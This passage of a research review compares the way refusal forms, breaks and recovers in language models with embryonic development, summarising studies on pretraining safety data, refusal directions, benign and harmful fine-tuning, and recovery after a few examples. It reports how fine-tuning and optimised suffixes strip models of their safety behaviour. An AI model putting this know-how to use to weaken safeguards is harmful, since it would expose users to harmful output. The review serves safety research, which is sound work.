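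Afterwards, all the models went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned them for one epoch on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured attack success at each stage and generated replies in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten likeliest. SafeBeam, which needs the warning tag, extends ten partial replies at once and discards the half that seem most likely to produce the tag next. The safest start depended on the method:

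| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with suffixes optimised to defeat refusal | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The caption to the benign fine-tuning graph lists 0% or 20% as the best start with ordinary sampling, so the two probably gave similar results. Right after pretraining, the models pretrained without safety data were the least safe under ordinary sampling. After instruction tuning, they were still less safe than models with a start at 20% or 60%, even though all the models had by then trained on refusals.

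SafeBeam probably works better with an early start because it relies on the model's association between the tag and harmful content, which longer exposure strengthens. Consistent with this, a simple classifier separated safe from harmful text most accurately when it used the activations of models that had seen tagged data from the beginning. For ordinary sampling, which does not use the tag, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn language and facts before it can learn more than superficial rules about safety. None of their experiments tests this hypothesis.

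Introducing safety data early did not reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven standard tests was 37.2% when safety data began at the start of training, 36.7% when it began 20% of the way through, 35.6% when it began at 60%, and 36.1% with no safety data. On one of these tests, TriviaQA, the model with safety data from the start scored 12.7%, while the model with safety data from 60% scored 5.8%. The models therefore differed in factual recall as well as in when their safety data began.

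The greater difficulty is that start time also determined how much safety data a model received. The data were in the mix for 600 billion tokens of training when they were introduced at 0%, 480 billion at 20%, 240 billion at 60% and none in the last case. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. That argues against the idea that more is always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, which would produce the same ranking even if timing had no effect.

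The design also can't show early commitment, because every model that received safety data kept receiving them until pretraining ended. A test for a critical period would include safety data for 120 billion tokens of each model's training, but at different times, such as the first, third or last fifth of pretraining. If only the models given the data in the first fifth stayed safe, the comparison with blurred images would look much stronger.

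### The same text in the opposite order

A smaller experiment does hold the amount of safety text constant. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a copy of the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, saved after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining. They trained six branches from this copy, each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One branch was trained on ordinary web pages, another on mathematics, and a third on safety text, which described harmful scenarios and included unsafe draft replies with critiques of them. All six then had the same supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, here including some refusals, followed by the same preference training on general-purpose data.

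After supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about one percentage point of one another on refusal, ability and following instructions. Preference training then reduced refusal by 32.2 points in the branch trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the one trained on safety text. On the harmful prompts in XSTest, which also contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, refusal fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points respectively. The text used in the other four branches gave little or no protection against this loss.

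Lu and colleagues then trained two more branches on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. The safety text protected refusal only when it came last. When it came first, the 500 million tokens of ordinary text that followed removed its benefit. This is the reverse of a critical period, in which early experience matters much more than later experience. Sam and colleagues' three groups all ended pretraining on safety data, and this result suggests that ending on it may have mattered more than when it was introduced.

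In a copy of OLMo 2 already trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the same 500 million tokens of safety text gave almost no protection. Both orders also fell within a short stretch of training, so the experiment provides little evidence about safety text in the first few billion tokens. But the original result also held in a second model family, Pythia, and under reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task.

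After supervised fine-tuning, the branches scored almost the same on a standard refusal test, so the test did not show which one would later lose more of its refusal. Similarly, embryologists can't tell a specified cell from a determined one in neutral surroundings.

### When a working refusal direction appears

To find out when refusal forms, researchers compare checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The comparison used the cosine between directions,

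cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 if two directions *a* and *b* are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

Before post-training, the model already had a precursor, a direction along which harmful and harmless requests differed. Its cosine with the finished model's refusal direction was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This is about twice what Reblitz-Richardson's control for unrelated directions would normally reach (0.070), so the two directions are weakly related. Across 13 checkpoints from the last stage before post-training, the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, while the precursor's cosine with its own final form rose from 0.93 to 1. The precursor therefore stabilised without turning towards the later refusal direction.

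The model's representation of moral content developed very differently from its refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found the moral representation by comparing activations on moral and neutral text. At step 1,000 of pretraining, its cosine with its final pretrained form was already 0.869, rising to 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees (a cosine of 0.757), and later training left it there. If post-training had only rotated the refusal precursor by a similar amount, the precursor's cosine with the finished refusal direction would be near 0.76, far above the measured 0.155.

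Moral content isn't quite the same as harm, but the contrast fits what the image experiments suggest. The model forms its understanding early and keeps it, while most of the refusal mechanism develops later.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) compared five published versions of the small OLMo 2 model using 60 harmful prompts. The pretrained version rarely refused, and erasing its candidate refusal direction made almost no difference. All four later versions, starting with the supervised fine-tuned one, refused nearly every prompt. Erasing the direction reduced refusal in all four, but much less after supervised fine-tuning than after preference training. The direction barely moved after supervised fine-tuning, so later training mainly changed how much refusal depended on it.

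Labunets cautions that the versions differ in their data, objectives and training history, so the comparison can't show which part of post-training caused the change. A further analysis linked the refusal direction to the repeated opening words of refusals in the training data, so more varied wording might produce a different mechanism.

### Refusals before post-training

The OLMo results suggest that refusal comes almost entirely from post-training, but base models, which have only been pretrained, sometimes refuse too. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models: Qwen 1.5 with half a billion parameters, Gemma 2 with 9 billion and the first Llama with 7 billion. The base models refused, on average, 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%.

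Kissane and colleagues also tested the chat models' refusal directions in the base models. Adding a direction raised the base models' refusal of harmful requests to over 88%. In Qwen and Gemma, erasing the direction stopped nearly all refusals. They conclude that in these two models, chat training strengthened a mechanism that pretraining had already produced.

The mechanism may have come from another chatbot. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 postdate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and their pretraining text may include its refusals. A commenter on *Base LLMs refuse too* added that developers had not trained either model on unfiltered web text. The first Llama's web data predate ChatGPT, yet it still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and its own direction often produced claims that it did not understand the request or could not do it. Erasing the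 direction did not stop the refusals. Pythia, which has public training data, refused only 13%. Models can therefore tend to refuse without exposure to ChatGPT, but the chatbot-like mechanism might require it.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran the transfer the opposite way, from the base model to later versions. They compared the base Llama-3.1-8B, a version given supervised fine-tuning by another developer, and Meta's finished version. The table shows how many of 100 harmful prompts each version refused after the researchers erased a direction.

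| Direction erased | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 99 | 98 |
| From the base model | 17 | 99 | 95 |
| From the fine-tuned model | – | 79 | 36 |
| From the finished model | – | – | 1 |

Erasing the base model's refusal direction hardly affected refusal in either later version, and its cosine similarity with their refusal directions was very low. By contrast, the direction that separates true from false statements was similar in all three versions and worked about equally well whichever version it came from. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training preserves the model's representation of truth but changes its representation of refusal.

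One result was an exception. When the base model's direction was added while the models read harmless prompts, the fine-tuned model refused 85% of them, compared with 1% normally. With the same addition, the finished model refused only 8%. So the fine-tuned model could still respond to the base model's direction, even though its refusal of harmful requests didn't depend on that direction.

Kissane and colleagues found that directions from later models work in base models, but Du and colleagues found that directions from base models mostly don't work in later models. Both results are possible if a base model can already refuse in response to some internal signals, and post-training makes it produce a stronger or different signal. A base model that starts refusing when a researcher adds a chat model's direction may be like Hörstadius's animal cells, which could respond to micromeres but did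 not produce the signal themselves.

Refusal therefore comes partly from pretraining and partly from post-training. During pretraining, models learn to recognise harm and pick up some ways of turning a request down, and certain models also form a direction that chat training later uses. Post-training makes refusal reliable and, in OLMo and Llama 3.1, builds most of the mechanism that controls it. How much each stage contributes probably depends on how much chatbot-written text was in the pretraining data, though nobody has varied that amount while keeping everything else the same.

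### A body plan that repeats

Even if a structure always forms at the same point in training, later training may still change it. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) is a good case for examining this, because its comparison with embryos is explicit. Wang, Baker and colleagues followed a tiny transformer, with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads in two layers, through about 50,000 training steps. They repeated the training with three other seeds, the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data.

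For each token in a sample of text, the researchers measured its susceptibility to each head, a number that describes how small changes in the head's weights relate to the model's success in predicting that token. Every token then had a list of 16 numbers, as a cell has a list of gene activities. The researchers used these lists to map the tokens, placing tokens with similar lists close together.

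At step 900 the map was a thin strip with little order. Later, a group of space and line-break tokens separated from it. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500 the strip thickened, as the model developed its induction heads. The resulting layout, which the researchers call a body plan, was much the same with all four seeds, although different heads produced it in each.

These results do not show commitment, because Wang and colleagues did not remove a structure to see whether it came back, or change the training data to see whether it went away. The regularity has another possible explanation, as it did in the worm *C. elegans*. The four models had the same architecture and the same kind of text, so they may have developed alike simply because they faced the same task. The map also changed after its early structure had formed. The group of space tokens was separate at step 9,000 but had rejoined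 the main strip by step 17,500. Maps of this kind can distort distances, so this may exaggerate what happened inside the model, but it shows that an early arrangement need not be the final one.

The same functions appeared with different seeds, but different heads performed them, which is also evidence against a strict mosaic.

### Lasting influence without an early mechanism

Even if refusal mostly forms in post-training, pretraining can still affect how it turns out. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models shown favourable text about AI during pretraining remained better aligned than a baseline after identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Those data included 176,000 safety examples, so the effect persisted through substantial direct safety training.

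Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied which requests a model refuses. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, they took three separately pretrained models of one billion parameters and safety-trained two copies of each on the same examples in different orders. They then sampled 20 replies from each of the 150 resulting models to each of about 3,200 prompts that disguise a harmful request.

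For each pair of models, the researchers correlated the rates at which the two failed to refuse each prompt. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 for models from runs on different data. Each run left a pattern so distinct that the researchers could match every model with its twin among the 75 runs.

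Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, and therefore the same starting weights and order of data, so only small irregularities in the computation could make the two repeats differ. The resulting models had an average correlation of 0.844 with one another and the original, only slightly higher than that between models from unrelated runs on the same data. Which harmful requests a model refuses after safety training therefore depends partly on something that happens during pretraining and that the seed doesn't determine.

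This influence is lasting, but it doesn't require an early refusal mechanism or early commitment. Two pretraining runs may represent the same request slightly differently, so the same refusal examples may generalise differently from each. The models were small, and the judge that scored their replies missed many refusals, but the researchers found the same pattern when they labelled 1,200 replies themselves.

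By contrast, the choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the particular run for 32% and the order of the safety training for 19%. A comparison using one model for each of two data collections ranked them in the wrong order 23% of the time. Sam and colleagues' start times therefore call for caution, since they seem to have pretrained only one model for each version of their experiment. A small gap between a start at 0% and one at 20% could come from the run alone.

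Chang and colleagues compared only finished pretraining runs, so the differences between the runs could have arisen at any point. These differences may not have arisen early, given how much the last 500 million tokens mattered to Lu and colleagues' branches.

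## Whether safety behaviour returns after further training

When Lu and colleagues gave their OLMo branches general-purpose preference training, the models lost much of the refusal they had just learned. Driesch's isolated cells became whole larvae without any example to copy, so the closest equivalent would be a model that regained its lost refusal while training on something else. Researchers usually supply new examples of refusal instead, which is a weaker test of regulation because the examples already contain the missing behaviour.

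### A hundred harmless examples

Models can quickly lose much of their refusal behaviour. Guo and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and fine-tuned three versions of each on ordinary instructions with helpful answers: the developer's release, one trained on 256 additional safety examples, and one trained on about 10,000. The versions with additional safety training began with an attack success rate of 0%. After 100 harmless examples, attacks succeeded 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% of the time in the three Llama versions, and 63.6%, 72.4% and 67.5% of the time in the Qwen versions.

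Other abilities also declined, especially in Llama. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Llama version with 256 safety examples fell from 66% to 52%, while the matching Qwen version fell from 74% to 71%. The Qwen results are therefore stronger evidence that benign fine-tuning damages refusal in particular.

Some researchers had attributed the loss of safety behaviour after harmless training to a few unusual examples that change the weights in much the same way as harmful data. Guo and colleagues tested this by training Llama on the 100 harmless examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful data. Attack success was lower in most cases, but it still exceeded 50% in every version.

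Training on more harmless data did not restore refusal. With 5,000 examples instead of 100, attack success was 3 to 11 points lower in five of the six versions and 8 points higher in the sixth. Even where attack success fell, refusal may not have returned. After 5,000 examples, the Llama models scored only 28% to 31% on MMLU, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that has lost so much knowledge may give less usable harmful answers.

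### What survives in the later layers

To find out what had gone wrong inside the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, Guo and colleagues converted the residual stream after each layer into token scores, as though that layer were the last. They then subtracted the highest score of a complying opening from the highest score of a refusing one. This margin is much like the refusal gap that Liu and colleagues used.

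Before the benign fine-tuning, the refusing score grew through the late layers and overtook the complying score. Afterwards, the refusing score still grew in the middle and late layers, but the complying score rose earlier and went higher. So something that favours refusal survived the fine-tuning. But the measurement covered only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show that the surviving signal depends on recognising harm.

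They also copied the residual stream for the first token of the reply from the intact model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying it after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original margin. That figure alone means little, because the model computes its token scores directly from this state, so the copy replaces nearly the whole answer. Copying the stream at earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers turned an intact signal back towards compliance.

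A measure of sensitivity points to the same part of the network. Guo and colleagues estimated how strongly a small change to each block of weights could affect the probability of refusing. After benign fine-tuning, this sensitivity had grown 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP. In a comparison model trained to answer science questions, the sensitivity of its correct answers grew only 1.2-fold. They conclude that the model still represents harm but its late layers no longer turn this into refusal. The result from copying activations supports this best, since the other two measurements show only what changed alongside the behaviour.

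### Ten examples, or one

Refusal returned after fewer examples than had removed it. In both model families, 10 safety examples reduced attack success to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The recovery fraction was therefore 1. General knowledge remained far below its original level. The Llama version with 256 safety examples scored 30.6% on MMLU before the 50 safety examples and 32.7% after them, compared with 66% originally.

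The fixed apology described earlier, which restored part of the refusal without any training, worked much better in the version with 10,000 safety examples than in the one with 256. This suggests that some effect of the earlier safety training remained. It may have been only a habit of following an apology with a refusal, which the 10,000 examples had reinforced far more than the 256.

Guo and colleagues don't report how often the restored models refused harmless requests. The ability tests are a poor substitute for that measurement. Tests of this kind usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to preset answers, so a model that refused every request in conversation might still do well on them.

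In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each on a single safety example, a refusal of a request about getting around security checks. The table gives attack success at each stage.

| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
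| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The safety example left all three models slightly safer than they were originally. It didn't make them refuse everything, since models fine-tuned to write database queries or summarise conversations did these tasks as well after the example as before. But those tasks look nothing like harmful requests, so they don't test whether the models began refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

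This recovery also relied on more information than one example contains, because an algorithm picked the example from 256 candidates, partly by how closely the repaired model matched the original safe model on harmful prompts. For GPT-4.1, a closed model, OpenAI's fine-tuning service required at least 10 examples, and training on them lowered the attack success rate from 12.4% to 0%.

To explain the speed of this recovery, *Safety at One Shot* examines the gradient, the direction in which training pushes the weights. Safety examples push the weights mostly in a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the push from harmful examples. Training on a single refusal could therefore cancel much of the effect of many harmful examples. If so, the recovery consists largely of removing what was suppressing the safety behaviour, and the model has little to relearn.

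### The pull back to pretraining

A theory called elasticity tries to explain why the original loss is so easy. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, define it as the tendency of a post-trained model to return towards its pretrained behaviour after a small amount of further training. They compare the model to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, so the weaker spring stretches more. In a model, the size of each training dataset corresponds to the stiffness of a spring:

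*F* ∝ |*D*<sub>i</sub>| × Δ*d*<sub>i</sub>

Here |*D*<sub>i</sub>| is the size of a dataset, and Δ*d*<sub>i</sub> is how much further the model's outputs move from that dataset after new training. The product of the two is the same for every dataset, so the model's fit to a small dataset worsens more. Olmo 3 had about 130 times as much pretraining text as post-training text. By this rule, new training would move its outputs roughly 130 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data, though the theorem gives only the order of magnitude.

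In embryological terms, the pretrained model would correspond to the whole embryo and post-training to the injury. Refusal that disappears during benign fine-tuning would then be a case of regulation, with the model returning to its pretrained state rather than the safe one. The model might still refuse some harmful requests, since base models do too.

The theory doesn't account for the effect of training order found in experiments. It treats the model as if it had learned from all its datasets together, so their order makes no difference. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, however, 500 million tokens of safety text protected refusal only when they came last.

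Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first is that a model moves back towards its pretrained state more easily than it moves away from it. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on text generated by the others. In all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, training a later snapshot on an earlier one's text gave a lower error than the reverse. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The text from earlier snapshots might also have been easier to predict, which would lower the error even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained state.

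The second prediction is that a model rebounds faster if training has moved it further. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Gemma models on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe training started out safer, lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in copies of the small TinyLlama model that had been pretrained on more text. But the unsafe examples directly trained the models to give unsafe answers, so it is hard to tell from these results whether the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour or just learning from the new data.

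Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured the distance to the pretrained model directly. They fine-tuned two models on different selections from the same harmless dataset. One selection held the examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the weights most, and another held examples with moderate gradients. The table gives each resulting model's distance from the pretrained and safety-trained versions, using a standard measure of the difference between output probabilities.

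| Model | Examples | Distance from pretrained | Distance from safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Strong push | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate push | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Strong push | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate push | 0.68 | 0.06 |

The examples with a strong push moved both models away from the safety-trained version and towards the pretrained one, as elasticity predicts, and caused the largest loss of refusal. But the fine-tuned Llama was still much closer to its safety-trained version. Bach and colleagues also found that stronger individual pushes pointed slightly more in the direction from the safety-trained weights to the pretrained ones, but only in the last layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41. Many of the strong-push examples called for very short answers, which the chat models didn't normally give, so part of the movement may reflect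 a change in answer format.

Elasticity therefore reasonably explains some of the loss. It can't explain why ten examples restore refusal, because relearning refusal moves the model away from its pretrained state again.

### A rebound that works in both directions

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of how safety behaviour is lost and how it returns. Their alignment score *S* is the probability that a model gives an aligned reply, averaged over prompts. Depending on the experiment, "aligned" can mean safe or, in a test with film reviews, positive.

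The full theory follows replies token by token. In its simplest case, a reply is a single token and training on one reply doesn't directly change the score of any other, which Huang and colleagues call the identity kernel. One small training step then changes the alignment score by

Δ*S* = η *S*(1 − *S*) [(*a* − *b*) · *p* − *S* Σ*a*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup> + (1 − *S*) Σ*b*<sub>j</sub><sup>2</sup>]

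where η is the step size and *p* is how often each reply appears in the training data. The list *a* gives the probability of each aligned reply when the model gives an aligned one, and *b* does the same for the other replies. The first term in the brackets is the driving force, which is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned replies more than its other replies. The remaining two terms make up the rebound force.

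The rebound arises because training raises the scores of the replies in the data and lowers the score of each reply the model currently gives, in proportion to how often the model gives it. If the model nearly always refuses with one stock sentence, almost all of the reduction falls on that sentence. The sum of the squared probabilities of the replies measures this concentration, and is 1 for a single reply and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.

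Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, and its compliant answers are spread evenly over ten replies. If it always refuses in the same words, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it chooses among ten equally likely refusals, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about an eleventh as strong.

This equation has no term for the pretrained model. The rebound depends only on the model's current replies, and it pushes a harmful model towards safety just as readily as it pushes a safe model towards harm. If the model in the example gave one stock compliant answer 90% of the time and spread its refusals over ten replies, the rebound would be +0.89.

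Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about concentration by training Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of refusals to the same prompts. The narrowest set repeated one sentence, and the most varied contained full replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied refusals became safer and then lost their safety more slowly, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. This fits the theory, but the varied replies were also fuller than the repeated sentence, so their content may have helped too.

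### Relearning from the same score

The theory also predicts that two models with the same alignment score can relearn at different speeds. The score measures only how often a model gives aligned replies. Earlier training can also change which aligned replies the model favours, and this change may persist after the score has fallen. If the model is then trained on the same data again, the data match its favoured replies better, so the driving force is stronger. Huang and colleagues call the resulting speed-up "rehearsal priming".

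Their experiment had three stages. They used pretrained models with a little instruction training, so that earlier safety training would not confuse the results.

1. They trained copies of each model on safe replies for different lengths of time.
2. They trained the copies on unsafe replies until each one's safety score was back where it had started, to within half a percentage point.
3. They trained all the copies on the safe replies again.

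The copies with longer safety training in the first stage became safe faster in the third, although they all started it with nearly the same score. The pattern held in three repetitions with different samples and orders of data. It also appeared when the researchers replaced safety with positive or negative film reviews, so it isn't specific to safety.

Huang and colleagues found a trace of the earlier training before the third stage began. They measured the probability Gemma-2-2B assigned to each token of the safe replies from the first stage. The typical probability was about 25% in the original model. Among copies whose safety score had returned to the original level, it was about 32% in those given 128 steps of first-stage training and 35% in those given 1,024. There would have been no difference if the unsafe training had fully returned the models to their original state. Elasticity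 may still contribute to the loss, but it doesn't erase everything the models learned in the first stage.

This is good evidence that a model's history affects how quickly it relearns, but weaker evidence that refusal itself survived. The first and third stages used the same kind of replies, written by the same model, so the copies may have retained the wording. Copies with longer safety training may also have needed longer unsafe training to reach the matching score, so they could have differed in their total training on the prompts. A third stage with new requests and a different style of refusal would give stronger evidence that refusal survived.

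The theory holds only for small training steps, and it assumes that the way one example affects others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. It covers supervised fine-tuning with limited data, but not pretraining or preference training. Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces in a full-sized model, so their experiments show only that models behave broadly as the equation predicts.

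### Harmful behaviour returns as well

The same three-stage design shows that harmful behaviour can recover too. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, such as on bad advice, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. Huang and colleagues induced this in several models and then trained them on good advice, and the harmful behaviour fell sharply within a few steps. When they trained the models on bad advice again, the harmful behaviour returned quickly, and it returned faster in models that had originally been trained on bad advice for longer.

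The evidence here is somewhat less clear than for refusal. The test had only 44 prompts, so the researchers counted scores within three percentage points of each other as a match, and the trace in the token probabilities didn't grow steadily with exposure. Still, the effect was in the same direction. A model that behaves well after corrective training may therefore be easier to make harmful than one with no such history, even if both pass the same test.

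Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, alternated harmful and safety training in Llama 3.1 for five rounds. With each round, harmful training left the model slightly less harmful than it had the round before, and safety training left it slightly less safe. The model's general ability also declined modestly.

The five-round result doesn't necessarily contradict rehearsal priming, which might seem to predict the opposite, that each kind of training would work better every time. Huang and colleagues measured how quickly a behaviour returns from a matched score, while the five-round experiment measured how far each round of training got. That experiment also used a form of preference training, which the theory doesn't cover. Every round may leave traces of both behaviours, so each new round has more to overcome.

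Safety training in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* was also much less reliable than the recovery from one or ten examples. It usually restored only part of the lost safety, and the most effective method reduced Llama's general ability. Most of the harmful training had little effect on Gemma 2, but three of the six safety training methods then made it less safe.

The choice of safety data may explain much of this difference. Guo and colleagues and *Safety at One Shot* trained on plain refusals. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* drew its data from pairs of replies, in which the better reply might still be harmful, only less so than the other. If fast recovery depends on examples that closely match the missing behaviour, it is even less like regulation in an embryo.

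### Location names in a pruned network

The original components stayed in the network in all of these experiments, so they could have resumed their earlier function. Pruning is closer to Driesch's and Chabry's experiments because it removes parts. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned three small models they had trained to label the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently the neurons responded to location names and to other words, then removed the top half.

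The measure of performance was the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of names that it finds. In DistilBERT, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it, the score fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two epochs of retraining, it was 0.915, a recovery fraction of 0.98.

Recovering most of the performance in two epochs saves little, because the original model learned the task in only three, and a pruned model that had never learned it might also need about two. In DistilGPT2, which writes text, the score fell from 0.434 to 0.385 and then rose to 0.507 after eight epochs. This is well above the starting score, so the additional training evidently improved the model regardless of any repair.

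In a control, removing a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons reduced the score from 0.443 to 0.219, far more than removing the neurons that responded most to location names did. In that model, at least, a strong response to a concept was a poor guide to how much a neuron mattered for the task.

Lo and colleagues looked for the neurons that responded to location names after retraining. In DistilBERT, 22% of neurons in the last layer had originally responded strongly, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, that share had fallen to 9%, and the largest share was two layers earlier, where it had risen from 14% to 20%. Part of this shift may be automatic, because the measure ranks neurons against one another, so once the strongest are gone, others move up even if they haven't changed.

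The histories of individual neurons are better evidence of a change in function. One DistilBERT neuron at first responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining it responded strongly to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight it responded to a mixture of old and new words. Neurons that came to respond to location names tended to have responded to related words before, though Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship is loose.

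This result comes closer to regulative development than anything in the refusal experiments, because the surviving parts appear to have changed what they do. The comparison holds only if the pruned neurons stayed at zero throughout the retraining. The retraining also supplied the correct labels. Recognising a place name is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse, so the result shows what a network can do after such a loss, but not that refusal would recover in the same way.

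### Three explanations of a fast return

There are at least three reasons why refusal might return after a few examples, and they have different implications for the comparison with embryos.

The first explanation is masking, in which the original components still work but a stronger tendency to comply overrides them. It is best supported for refusal lost to benign fine-tuning. The refusing score still rises inside the model, an apology restores part of the behaviour without training, and safety and harmful examples push the weights in nearly opposite directions. Masking may not explain every kind of damage. When *The Art of (Mis)alignment* examined Gemma 2's layers on one harmful prompt, words of apology were still visible after some kinds of harmful training, but after the most effective kind the later layers favoured harmful words.

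Refusal might also be easy to learn from scratch. A pretrained model can already recognise harm and has read many ways of declining a request, so a few examples might be enough to connect the two in any model. Recovery would then not be evidence of what the damage had spared. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Huang and colleagues found that models with the same score relearned at different speeds. But familiar wording could have helped their models, and the experiments with one and ten examples did not control for it at all.

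Third, other components may rebuild the behaviour. Lo and colleagues' results suggest that this can happen when the original neurons are gone. Of the three explanations, only this one resembles regulation, and it has the least evidence so far in the case of refusal.

Two tests described earlier would help distinguish between these explanations: giving the same safety examples to a model that has never learned to refuse, and ablating the original refusal components after refusal has returned.

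| Explanation | Model never trained to refuse | Original components ablated after recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Learns more slowly | Refusal fails again |
| Cheap learning from scratch | Learns just as fast | Could go either way |
| Rebuilding by other components | Probably learns at a similar speed or more slowly | Refusal persists |

For the first test, researchers could start with two copies of one pretrained model and give both the same instruction training, but teach only one to refuse. They would then fine-tune both on harmless data until their attack success rates matched, and train both on the same ten refusals, with requests and wording that neither had seen. The released Llama and Qwen models can't serve as the untrained copy, because their developers already taught them to refuse.

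## Whether training can build in either pattern

Developers trained the models described so far without choosing where refusal would sit, and researchers later searched for the components responsible. Nguyen and colleagues found that the same pretrained Llama developed different refusal circuits under different training methods, which suggests that the pattern can be chosen in advance. Some researchers have trained networks to keep an ability in one removable place, while others have trained models to keep refusing after losing the direction that refusal depended on.

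### Reserving a place for an ability

In ordinary training, any example can change any weight. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked part of the gradient so that chosen examples changed only chosen parts of the network. To make an ability removable, they added extra neurons to some layers before training. When the model read selected words in text on the target topic, the extra neurons learned normally, while the original neurons in those layers learned little or nothing. After training, the researchers deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on other text.

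They first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The target was stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When all of these stories were labelled, data filtering, which leaves the target text out of training, withstood retraining on 64 of them better than the other removal methods. When some labels were missing, gradient routing worked better than filtering. But it made the model worse at other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

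In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the initial damage wasn't specific to virology. A difference appeared only after 32 steps of retraining on ordinary text, which restored more of the network's general ability than of its virology knowledge. Even after further training on two virology examples, the error was still 0.18 higher on virology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

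### Practising without the reserved weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced this general damage by training the network throughout to work without the reserved part. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves 64 MLP neurons and one of the 32 attention heads in every layer. The label on each piece of text determines which weights are active and which can change.

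| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | On | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as ordinary | Set to zero | Ordinary weights only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Text on the target topic can't directly update the ordinary weights. Switching the reserved weights off for ordinary text trains the other weights to work without them. At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. The network has already been trained with these weights off, whereas most ablations put a network into a state that never occurred in training.

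Their most realistic test targeted biology for removal from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Biology made up 3.7% of the text. After the removal, the model predicted text on general subjects about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5% less computation.

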